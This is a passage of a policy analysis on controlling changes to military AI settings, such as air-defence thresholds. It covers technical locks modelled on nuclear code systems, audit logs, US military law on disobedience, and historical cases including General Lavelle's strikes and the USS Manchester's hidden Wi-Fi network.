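| Article 36 | States in Additional Protocol I | Possibly, if the change alters the weapon's function |
| UN reports and resolutions on military AI | Nobody legally | No |

### Approving a range instead of a number

Officials who review weapons could approve a range of settings in advance, as the brigade did for its officer. The American test allows this, because a modified weapon needs a new senior review only if it falls outside the scope of what the officials approved. If they had tested and approved the munition at every threshold from 85 to 90, a change from 90 to 88 would plainly be within scope, while a change to 70 plainly would not.

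The US Food and Drug Administration already approves some changes to medical AI in advance. When a manufacturer submits a new device, it can include a plan that describes future software changes, how it will test them and what harm they could cause. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a fresh application. This civilian precedent does not show that advance approval would work in war, where an enemy tries to create conditions that the plan did not foresee.

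Approving a range also takes more testing. Suppose engineers test the air-defence system at five thresholds between 70 and 90, in two modes, during a raid and on a quiet night, for a total of 20 combinations. If the developer retrains the model every three months and the engineers repeat the whole set each time, they have 80 combinations to test each year. They could save time by testing just the two ends of the range, but only if performance changes smoothly between them.

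The people who use the system must then know the approved range. Suppose an approval covers thresholds from 70 to 90 in a raid, but only from 85 to 90 on a quiet night. That approval is of little use if the officer's screen shows a slider from 0 to 100 and the conditions are in a file at the Pentagon.

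## Technical limits on who can change a system

Engineers can build an approved range into the software. If the brigade allows thresholds from 70 to 90, the software can prevent the officer from moving the slider below 70, and nobody has to look up the order during a raid. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues more generally that legal and policy constraints work better when built into a system's design than when applied through occasional outside reviews.

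No known public case shows a technical limit stopping a tactical commander from changing military AI. The closest evidence comes from security rules for US government computers, a new US Army command platform, and the older precedent of nuclear weapons.

### Six protections

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Protection | What it requires | What it prevents | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
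| Separate permissions by role | An account with the right to make that change | People changing settings outside their job | Almost none after login |
| Approval by two people | Agreement from a second qualified person | One person acting alone, by mistake or on purpose | Seconds within a crew, minutes or more if the brigade must agree |
| Digitally signed software | An approved office's electronic signature on each new file | Installation of altered or unapproved software | About a second to check, but hours or days to get new software signed |
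| Fixed model versions | One named version until an authorised office replaces it, with the last approved one kept ready | Unannounced changes in behaviour, and being stuck with a bad update | None in normal use, minutes to go back |
| Bounds on settings | A value inside the approved range | Extreme settings | None inside the range, a full approval outside it |
| Permissions that expire | An end time for each permission | Changes that outlast the reason for them | None until the time runs out, then a new request |

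To sign a file digitally, the approving office uses a secret key to compute a code from its contents. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the code no longer matches. The signature shows where the file came from, but not whether the software works well, so a faulty model with a valid signature installs as easily as a good one. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, which sets out US government security rules for cloud services, requires organisations to block unsigned components, but lets each organisation choose which components the rule covers. An officer can change a threshold by typing it into a console, without installing a component, so signatures protect such settings only if engineers keep them in signed files.

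Two-person approval is only a useful check if the second person understands what they are approving. For nuclear weapons, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires each of the two to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action. A second crew member who doesn't know how many false alarms a threshold of 65 produces could approve that setting but couldn't judge whether it was a mistake.

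Even basic permissions can be missing from a new system. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2) combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). A company commander used it in a July 2026 exercise, as a photograph in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* shows. In September 2025 an internal Army memo listed a lack of role-based access control among the faults of an early prototype, dev.ua reported. The memo also warned that "we cannot see what users are doing", according to The Sunday Guardian. The Army says it has dealt with the problems, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The reports document missing controls on an AI platform, but they describe a security risk and not a change by a commander.

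### One change from request to activation

In an invented example, the enemy has started to use a drone that scores only 67. The air-defence officer wants to lower the threshold to 65 for 20 minutes, but their slider cannot be set below 70.

The officer's role allows moving the slider only within the limits, so the officer sends a request with a reason. The console adds the model version and the number of tracks on the screen. At the brigade, the duty officer, who knows what else is in the air, and a specialist with test results for that model at a threshold of 65 must both approve the request. If they do, the brigade's system signs a file that names the unit, the model version, the new limit and the time it ends. The unit's console checks the file and requires a second crew member to confirm the change. The threshold then drops to 65, neighbouring units receive a notice, and after 20 minutes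 the console returns the threshold to 90.

The computers take a few seconds, and people account for nearly all the remaining delay. In the earlier queue model, with six requests an hour, a single approver had a 39% chance of answering within five minutes. If the duty officer and the specialist each have that chance, receive the request together and respond independently, both answer in time in 15% of cases. If the specialist sees the request only after the duty officer has approved it, the figure falls to 9%. During a five-minute raid, requiring two people at the brigade to agree is therefore close to a ban on changes. Two people in the crew could agree within seconds, but they see the same screen and are both afraid of the drones, so the second is less likely to catch the first one's mistake.

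Installing a new model takes longer. The developer retrains the model on pictures of the new drone, testers run it, an approved office signs it, and the unit loads it between raids. If it then labels flocks of birds as hostile, the crew can return to the previous version in minutes. The brigade can safely allow this without a new request because officials have already approved that version, although it will again miss the new drone.

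### The code that arms a nuclear weapon

A permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) said that the later Cold War devices protected weapons in remote places near potential battlefields. A thief or an unauthorised officer who held one of these weapons could not have used it without the code.

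Other US nuclear weapons use related controls. According to the Department of Defense, the crews of land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers need a code from outside, which they receive once the president has authorised the weapons' use. The Navy adopted this late, completing its submarine system only in 1997. One submariner, writing for the Naval Submarine League, complained that advocates of code locks on submarines gave little credit to the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers.

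A lock can also stop a legitimate order, so trust was not the only issue. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always be usable when the president orders it, even after a devastating attack, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one aim can harm the other. A code makes unauthorised use less likely but may fail to arrive when the president wants the weapon used. If leaders hand out codes in advance, a surprise attack is less likely to disarm them, but a confused or disobedient officer could then use the weapon. According to Feaver, the best balance shifts with technology and the threat.

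If the nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59 had needed a code from Moscow, Savitsky's order to prepare it in October 1962 would have been far less dangerous. But the torpedo would also have been useless if war had really begun and the submarine could not receive the code.

Advance authority and code locks can also defeat each other. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised US forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time for the president to decide. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They point out that a commander with this authority must already have everything needed to give a valid launch order, since the arrangement is meant for times when nobody can reach the president.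 The same applies to the air-defence officer. If the console has to check with the brigade before it allows 70, the officer can't use the pre-approved limits when the radio link fails, so engineers have to store those limits on the console beforehand.

Feaver and Geers also think the case for advance authority is much stronger for defensive weapons, which are useful only briefly and may do less harm if someone fires them without permission. By that reasoning, the software should allow the air-defence officer more freedom than a company commander who wants to shell a hill across a border.

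### Why the dilemma is harder for AI

Units use AI every day and have to keep changing it, whereas nuclear crews train for an order that may never come. In a 2025 letter quoted by The Washington Times (2025), US Army leaders called updates to warfighting systems a "requirement for survival". A lock that slowed updates would also work against the Department of Defense's requirement that autonomous weapons be quick to reprogram.

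Even rare faults will occur regularly if a lock is used often. Suppose 200 units each make five authorised changes a day. A lock that wrongly refuses one change in 1,000 would then block a unit about once a day on average, perhaps in the middle of a raid. US nuclear designers must keep the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions, before the arming signals arrive, to no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. That standard covers accidents, and engineers meet it partly with physical barriers that keep electrical energy away from critical parts. An AI model that changes every few months is much harder to test to anywhere near that standard.

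Updates can also change the effect of a setting. Suppose the officer may set the threshold between 70 and 90, and a new model scores every object ten points higher than the old one did. A threshold of 70 now admits objects that used to score 60. The slider still stops at 70, the signature is still valid and nobody has disobeyed an order, but the system is less strict than the brigade intended. Permission to use a range should therefore be suspended when the model changes, until testers have checked the range again.

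The number of units makes this harder to manage. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US Army began giving NGC2 to the corps in September 2026. *Army Modernization* (GAO, 2026) gives a tentative goal of supplying it to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of the 2032 financial year, and notes that units may choose different software for different situations. A headquarters that sends out a new limit would have to know which software and model each unit is running.

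It is also harder to define which changes to a setting should never be allowed. A nuclear detonation without the president's authority is forbidden in any circumstances, but a threshold of 70 may be right in a raid and wrong on a quiet night. Software can check who is requesting a change, what number they want and whether five unidentified tracks are approaching, but it can't reliably check whether those tracks are friendly drones returning to base.

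Feaver and Geers found a similar difference with cyber weapons. The United States is under cyber attack almost constantly and tolerates minor attacks, so the always/never dilemma does not apply to cyber weapons as it does to nuclear ones. Much military AI is closer to the cyber case, because most bad settings waste time and only a few get people killed. The Department of Defense accepts some risk even for autonomous weapons. Its directive calls for an acceptably low chance of unintended attacks, and states that this does not mean never engaging a target. For AI, "never" therefore means "rarely enough", and someone has to decide how rare that is for each setting.

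### The "decision sovereignty" proposal

A 2026 proposal would put much of this machinery under state control. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define decision sovereignty as a state's or authorised military institution's control over six parts of an AI-supported decision:

- **Policy:** which outputs may inform which actions.
- **Routing:** which model or reviewer handles each task.
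- **Versions:** which model runs, when it changes and how to go back.
- **Constraints:** when the system must refuse a task or pass it to a superior.
- **Audit:** the logs and explanations.
- **Action:** final approval, especially for lethal force.

Commercial models would supply analysis and remain replaceable. State-owned software would stand between them and any action, so the armed forces could change suppliers without losing their rules or records.

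The proposal responds to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the threats it lists concern suppliers. A company might build restrictions into its model, update it, withdraw it or keep its workings hidden, or officers might gradually adapt their habits to the product. None of these threats involves an officer who disobeys. A battalion commander who lowers a threshold without permission is part of the state, so the change does not benefit the supplier. Wei and Shu do not settle which level of command should hold each kind of control.

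Taking control from a supplier could let a unit change more settings. A battalion probably can't alter a refusal rule inside a company's model. If the armed forces own the rule, they need administrators who can change it, and some of them may work for the battalion commander. Separating roles and requiring two people to approve changes would then matter more.

Parts of the proposal would still help against disobedience. Fixed versions restrict a commander as well as a company. Wei and Shu also want to prevent a model's output from directly triggering force, which would rule out the sergeant's script that sent each "hostile" label straight to a launcher. Applied strictly, this would also prohibit automatic air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to act. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Its public version withholds the internal methods and leaves performance under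 degraded communications to later research.

### Locks that stay shut and locks that open

Engineers must decide what happens to a lock when the link to the brigade fails. If it stays locked, the officer can't set the threshold below 70, and the drones that score 67 get through. If it unlocks by default, the officer can choose any setting without the brigade seeing it. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that "fails impotent", meaning it can't do its job when leaders need it.

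In the earlier example of 100 proposed changes, the pre-approved limits left out 22, of which 10 were sensible and 12 were mistakes. If the link is down, a lock that stays shut blocks all 22, and one that opens allows them all. On these rough figures, opening is better only if losing a sensible change is more than 1.2 times as bad as allowing a mistake. That might be true of a setting that shows more tracks on the officer's own screen, where a mistake mainly wastes time, but it is unlikely to be true of automatic fire near an airport. The default for each setting should therefore depend on the worst harm a mistake could cause.

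Wei and Shu accept that staying shut may be safer, but call it "strategically brittle" if the unit has nothing to fall back on. The US directive on autonomous weapons offers one fallback. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or get further input from its operator. This works without a link to the brigade if the operator is nearby.

During testing of NGC2, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections, Axios reported. In another test, monitoring software automatically isolated an application that was behaving oddly while investigators checked it. Isolation is a sensible protection against an intruder, but if the application were the crew's only picture of the air, isolating it during a raid could do more harm than the suspected fault. According to GAO, Army evaluators left simulated loss of communications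 to later events after an earlier test in January and February 2026.

Some emergencies need local access that nobody planned in detail. US government security rules have long allowed emergency accounts, which organisations can activate quickly in a crisis without the normal authorisation, as SIMP's *NIST 800-53 Rev4* explains. The air-defence console could have a similar permission that let two crew members, if they agreed, set the threshold to 65 once, for ten minutes. The console would report the change as soon as the link returned. The danger is practical drift, in which crews might come to use the permission in every raid.

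### What a lock cannot reach

Technical limits work best against changes to settings, data and models. They do little about an officer who ignores the system's advice, and they do not apply to tools outside the system. During the NGC2 exercise, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their tablets. That was harmless and probably wise, but software limits cannot constrain a commander who plans on a whiteboard, or a company commander who shells a hill with artillery not connected to the AI system.

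Tighter limits may push officers towards such alternatives. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in nuclear forces, in which restrictions that make it hard for subordinates to do their jobs also give them a reason to find other ways of working, which their superiors may not know about or fully understand. Feaver therefore ranks the people who carry out the rules above the procedures, and the procedures above the hardware.

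Making the protections less of a burden also helps. An early version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. Their commanders pressed the vendors for a new design, which let soldiers log in once while the security checks continued in the background.

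## Records, investigation and punishment after an unauthorised act

An officer who gets around a technical limit, or acts where none applies, may still be held accountable later. No public record shows a military punishing a tactical commander for changing an AI system without permission, so the evidence on how well such accountability works comes from older cases.

Suppose the brigade has fixed the threshold at 90, the air-defence officer lowers it to 70 during a raid, and the unit shoots down a friendly drone. Someone first has to notice the change, which is likely after a loss but much less likely if nothing went wrong. The brigade then secures the console's logs before anyone updates the software, and an investigator from outside the unit finds out what changed, who changed it and who knew.

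In the US forces, a commander usually decides whether to drop the matter, reprimand the officer, impose limited punishment without a trial, or send the case to a court-martial, a military criminal court. If the charge might be murder or manslaughter, an independent military prosecutor decides whether to bring it.

### What a usable record contains

The entries in this table are invented.

| Item | Entry | What it helps to establish |
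|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Model 4.2; officer's account moved the threshold from 90 to 70 at 02:14 | Who changed what, and whether testers had checked that setting |
| System's output | Track 31 scored 72 and received a "hostile" label | Whether the system would have labelled it at 90 |
| Human decision | Officer approved the shot nine seconds after the label appeared | How much checking was possible |
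| Time available | Track four minutes away; request to the brigade at 02:13, no answer | Whether the officer could have waited |
| Orders in force | Brigade order fixing the threshold at 90, opened on this console at 18:05 | Whether the officer had authority, and knew the limit |

Without the last two rows, an investigator could establish that the officer changed the setting, but not whether the change was unauthorised or how urgent it was. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft requirement for military systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic. Those records would cover the system's output, but not necessarily the orders or the unanswered request.

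An officer who can edit the log can also hide an unauthorised change. Engineers can make this harder by having the system send a copy of the log to the brigade, or by giving each entry a code computed from the previous entry, so that missing or altered entries can be detected. While the enemy is jamming the link to the brigade, the only copy is on the console, and a drone strike on the console would destroy it.

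### Breaches of orders and war crimes

Two articles of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US forces, cover most disobedience. Article 90 makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. The superior must have given the command to that subordinate personally, as when a brigade commander radios the officer to leave the threshold at 90. Standing orders come under Article 92, which covers three offences:

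- **General orders.** Violating a lawful general order or regulation, such as one from the defence secretary, is an offence even if the accused had not heard of it.
- **Other orders.** Failing to obey any other lawful order is an offence only if the accused knew of the order and had a duty to obey it.
- **Dereliction.** It is an offence to fail in a duty wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency, if the accused knew of the duty or reasonably should have.

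A colonel usually commands a brigade and normally can't issue general orders in this sense. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove that the officer knew of the brigade's limit, which protects an officer whose radio was dead when the order went out. Dereliction could cover a change that no order mentioned, for example if the officer had a duty to read the test results and neglected to. It does not cover ineptitude, so an officer who did their best but misjudged the false alarms has committed no offence.

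Service members must also refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot people who are plainly surrendering. Under US court-martial rules, obedience is no defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, also rules out the defence for manifestly unlawful orders. An order to lower a threshold to 70 normally isn't manifestly unlawful, because its lawfulness depends on error rates and surroundings that the officer may not know.

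A breach of orders is not necessarily a war crime. The officer who shot down the friendly drone disobeyed the brigade but did not attack civilians. But an officer who obeys an order to bomb a crowded market does commit a war crime. Article 8 of the Rome Statute covers *intentionally* directing attacks against civilians, so an officer who honestly misidentifies a target does not commit this crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as sufficient for a similar crime. Under that standard, an officer who knew that most flags at the looser setting were false and fired without checking them would face a greater risk of conviction.

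Under Article 28, a military commander is also responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. If the brigade's logs showed a unit repeatedly firing on civilians, a commander who never read the logs could be liable. This liability requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine's error is not a crime.

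The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, but it accepts the principle of command responsibility. In 1946 its Supreme Court let stand the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on that basis. However, the Uniform Code has no separate offence of command responsibility, so prosecutors would probably charge an American commander who ignored such logs with dereliction of duty.

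### General Lavelle's strikes on North Vietnam

General John Lavelle took command of the US Seventh Air Force in Saigon in July 1971. At the time, American fighters escorting reconnaissance aircraft could strike a missile or gun site in the southern part of North Vietnam only if it fired at American aircraft or was "activated against" them. In practice, a site counted as activated when the pilot heard a tone warning that a radar had locked on. In *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, Clodfelter (2026) reconstructs the case from hearings, documents and White House tapes, and argues that Lavelle broke no rules.

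In late 1971 North Vietnam linked its radars, so missile crews could track aircraft with distant radars and turn on their own radars only at the last moment, leaving pilots almost no warning. Lavelle concluded that enemy radar was always activated against any American aircraft over the North, and that his pilots therefore did not have to wait for a particular site to react.

The false reports began with a strike on the airfield at Dong Hoi on 23 January 1972. The crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted, and Lavelle said they could not report "no reaction". He later testified that he had meant the radar counted as a reaction. But his director of operations, Major General Alton Slay, told the wing to report enemy fire. The form listed four kinds of reaction but not radar, so the analysts chose anti-aircraft artillery, as they did after later strikes. Slay also asked for accurate reports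 and gave them to Lavelle.

Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at the wing's base in Thailand, wrote to his senator about the false reports. The letter reached the Air Force chief of staff, General John Ryan, in early March, four months after the first disputed strike and about six weeks after the first false report. The strikes became known only because of that letter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

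The Air Force's inspector general found that Lavelle had ordered 28 missions, totalling 147 sorties, that broke the rules. Ryan removed Lavelle, who retired in April, and a Senate committee voted 14 to 2 to retire him as a major general, two ranks below the one he had held. He did not face a court martial. The Pentagon's general counsel said that a criminal charge of falsifying records required proof of intent to deceive, and that investigators could show for only one of the missions that the enemy had not fired. Slay and the wing commander, Charles Gabriel, later became four-star generals, and Gabriel went on to head the Air Force.

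The dispute reopened when researchers examined President Nixon's tapes. On 3 February 1972, Nixon told his ambassador to South Vietnam that Lavelle's superior, General Creighton Abrams, could hit missile sites, adding, "Do it, but don't say it." That June, Nixon said publicly that Lavelle had exceeded his authority. In 2010 the Pentagon decided that the tapes showed Lavelle had permission, as Federal News Network's *Vietnam Era General Exonerated* (2010) reported. The Senate committee still refused to restore his rank. Congress restored one of his two lost stars in the 2025 defence act, after a review panel declined to call his service in Vietnam honourable.

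The tapes are weaker evidence than the Pentagon's conclusion suggests. Nixon's remark can't have authorised the strikes in November and January, and it concerned missile sites, whereas Dong Hoi was an airfield. Nor would permission to bomb have allowed anyone to report enemy fire that never happened. Lavelle himself said there was "no question of false reports", but that he had not seen them at the time, according to WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012).

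Clodfelter has better evidence that superiors encouraged Lavelle. Lavelle said Defence Secretary Melvin Laird told him in November 1971 to make maximum use of his existing authority and promised support in Washington. In December, an envoy of the Joint Chiefs urged field commanders to apply the rules more aggressively and said the Chiefs would not question their aiming points.

### The hidden network on USS Manchester

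The senior enlisted sailors of USS Manchester, a small US warship, had no such excuse when they fitted an unauthorised satellite internet dish to their ship in 2023. They wanted to message home, check sports scores and watch films. The case involved neither AI nor combat, but it shows how long people can hide a change to a ship from its captain.

Navy Times' *How Navy chiefs conspired to get themselves illegal warship Wi-Fi* (2024) uses the Navy's investigation to describe the scheme. Grisel Marrero, the ship's senior enlisted leader, and a colleague bought a Starlink kit for $2,800 before the ship sailed for the western Pacific in April. Someone mounted the dish during a type of work period that the crew did not record in the deck logs. Marrero typed the password into each chief petty officer's device herself, so nobody else could join.

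The captain, Commander Colleen Moore, heard rumours of the network in May. She asked Marrero, who denied it existed and then renamed it to look like a wireless printer. Marrero also removed a sailor's note about it from the captain's suggestion box. Moore and her deputies searched the inside of the ship three times but never checked the outside. During the second search the "printer" appeared on their own devices, although the ship had no such printers. On 14 July Moore assured the crew that there was no secret network.

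A civilian technician found the dish on 18 August, four months after the ship sailed, while installing an authorised satellite system. The combat systems officer photographed it but did not tell Moore, who heard about it from another officer six days later. Marrero then gave Moore doctored usage charts to suggest that the chiefs had used the network only in port, but the company's billing statements showed use at sea. Marrero confessed on 26 August.

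At a court-martial in March 2024, Marrero pleaded guilty to wilful dereliction of duty and making false official statements. The court also convicted her of obstructing justice and reduced her by one rank. According to *Navy Confirms Just One More Chief, Officer Punished for Illicit Wi-Fi Network* (2024), another 18 chiefs and one officer went to disciplinary hearings, but only one of the chiefs received a formal letter of instruction, and the officer received a "non-punitive" letter of concern. Moore also received a letter, and her superior withdrew the recommendation for her to command a larger ship.

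KPBS's *'Heinous and egregious conduct' among one ship's chiefs in illegal Wi-Fi scheme* (2024) reported that the investigation found the network had not compromised the ship or its operations. If a technician had not found the dish by chance, the chiefs might have kept the network for the rest of the deployment. An AI setting has no visible hardware to find, so a log outside the unit's control is more important. Starlink's billing statements served as such a log in this case, because Marrero could alter her copies but not the company's originals.

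### Whether punishment deters

Lavelle could not have predicted from his superiors' reactions which strikes would end his career. Ryan berated him for poor bombing after the November raids and later condemned those raids as violations. The Joint Chiefs told Abrams that a raid on a radar station on 5 January 1972 had broken the rules and must not happen again, but the inspector general left it off the list of unauthorised strikes. The list did include the Dong Hoi strike of 23 January, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had presented to Nixon as an example to follow.

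Superiors who excuse successful disobedience weaken the threat of punishment for everyone. In the earlier model of waiting, if four in five unauthorised changes succeed and superiors forgive those, the expected penalty falls from 4 to 0.8. Hinting at approval has a similar effect, and lets the superior deny having approved the change if it goes wrong. A commander who receives such a hint can protect themselves by asking for written approval, though the superior may have hinted to avoid leaving a record.

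Harsher penalties can also make changes harder to discover. If doubling the penalty halves the chance of detection because witnesses are afraid to speak, the expected penalty stays the same. The Manchester's combat systems officer spent six days consulting mentors instead of telling the captain, and one chief volunteered to take the blame for the whole group. Both facts show how a close-knit group can delay an investigation, though neither proves that fear kept people quiet.

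An attempt at harsher punishment failed in a different way on the Manchester. Investigators recommended formal letters for 11 chiefs. The squadron commander went further and ordered everyone involved to face a disciplinary hearing, but only one chief is known to have received a letter.

Higher command could deter unauthorised changes more by checking more often than by punishing more severely. If the brigade reviewed a random sample of setting changes each week, including harmless ones, officers could no longer count on a good result to keep a change hidden. The brigade would also have to treat equally reckless unauthorised changes the same way, whether they worked or failed.

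### Reporting without blame

US civil aviation encourages pilots to report their own mistakes by limiting the punishment. Since 1976, pilots have sent these reports to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. If the regulator learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and involved no accident or crime, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The same rules would not protect an officer who deliberately lowered a threshold.

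In 2026, Congress considered a draft programme for collecting reports of AI incidents and weaknesses from across the Pentagon, contained in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The programme would emphasise "non-punitive reporting" and give analysts access to logs. Incidents would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, and near misses that could have caused significant harm. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), noted that disclosures would be protected but found other details vague.

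Lowering the threshold to 65 against orders would probably count as an incident, because the system would then operate outside approved limits. Rejecting a sound recommendation probably would not count, because the definition concerns what the system does. The draft would protect someone who reports in good faith from punishment "on the basis of that report alone". An officer who admitted changing the threshold could therefore still be punished on the basis of the console's log, and would have reason not to report the change.

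A unit might hesitate to report an incident even if nobody were to blame. For incidents that need a department-wide response, the draft would require officials to confirm that any fixes were in place before the system's use continued. A crew that reported a serious fault could therefore lose its air defence until officials gave that confirmation. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by lending the unit another system or letting it use the faulty one with extra checks.

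The Senate committee's version would set up a repository to record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. A separate proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), combined a reporting mechanism with regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets by hand. Any of these plans may have changed before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December.

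Engineers investigating an incident need to know that a setting of 65 produces false alarms, regardless of who chose it, but a court needs to know who did. The Pentagon could let engineers use a crew member's report without passing it to prosecutors, who would have to build their case from the logs. A deliberate breach would remain punishable, and a crew member could report a fault without becoming the main witness against a colleague.

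### Whether AI leaves nobody responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if a sufficiently autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. He reasoned that the programmer could not have predicted the act, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Annett and Giordano make the milder claim that growing autonomy spreads authority among designers, commanders and operators and makes it less clear who is responsible for a result.

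One reply is that the commander chose to use the weapon. Someone who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians can be at fault for taking that risk, even without choosing the victim. This argument works when the commander knew or should have known about the danger. It is less convincing when the weapon had tested well and nobody had seen the failure before, though that may be an accident with no one at fault, as sometimes happens with ordinary weapons.

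A deliberate modification is usually much easier to attribute. Suppose the friendly drone scored 72. Investigators can run the recorded data through the same model at both settings and confirm that lowering the threshold caused the "hostile" label. They can identify the account that changed the setting from the log, and confirm from the order that the officer lacked authority. If the drone scored 93, the system would have labelled it hostile at either setting, so the change did not cause the label, although the officer still disobeyed the order.

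If nobody had touched the threshold and the drone scored 93, the investigation would be harder. The cause might be a gap in the training images, a test that left out that type of drone, a dirty sensor or a combination. Each person involved may have done a reasonable job. A court might find no individual guilty, even though the armed forces as an institution had bought, tested and fielded a system that failed.

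Some modifications are hard to trace. If six people share a login, investigators can tell from the log which console was used but not who used it. A language model may respond differently when given the same instruction again, so investigators can't easily show what effect the instruction had. An AI agent may also have acted on instructions from several users, none of whom saw what the others had told it to do.

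Naming a responsible officer in advance does not solve this. A Senate bill published by govinfo defines the "designated commander" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over it. That officer could be several levels above the crew and know nothing about a change made during a raid.

Easy attribution can also distort blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The air-defence officer's name is in the log, but the decision to have one overloaded person answer all the brigade's requests may be in the previous year's staffing plan. An investigator who looks only at the log will punish the officer and do nothing about the queue of requests.
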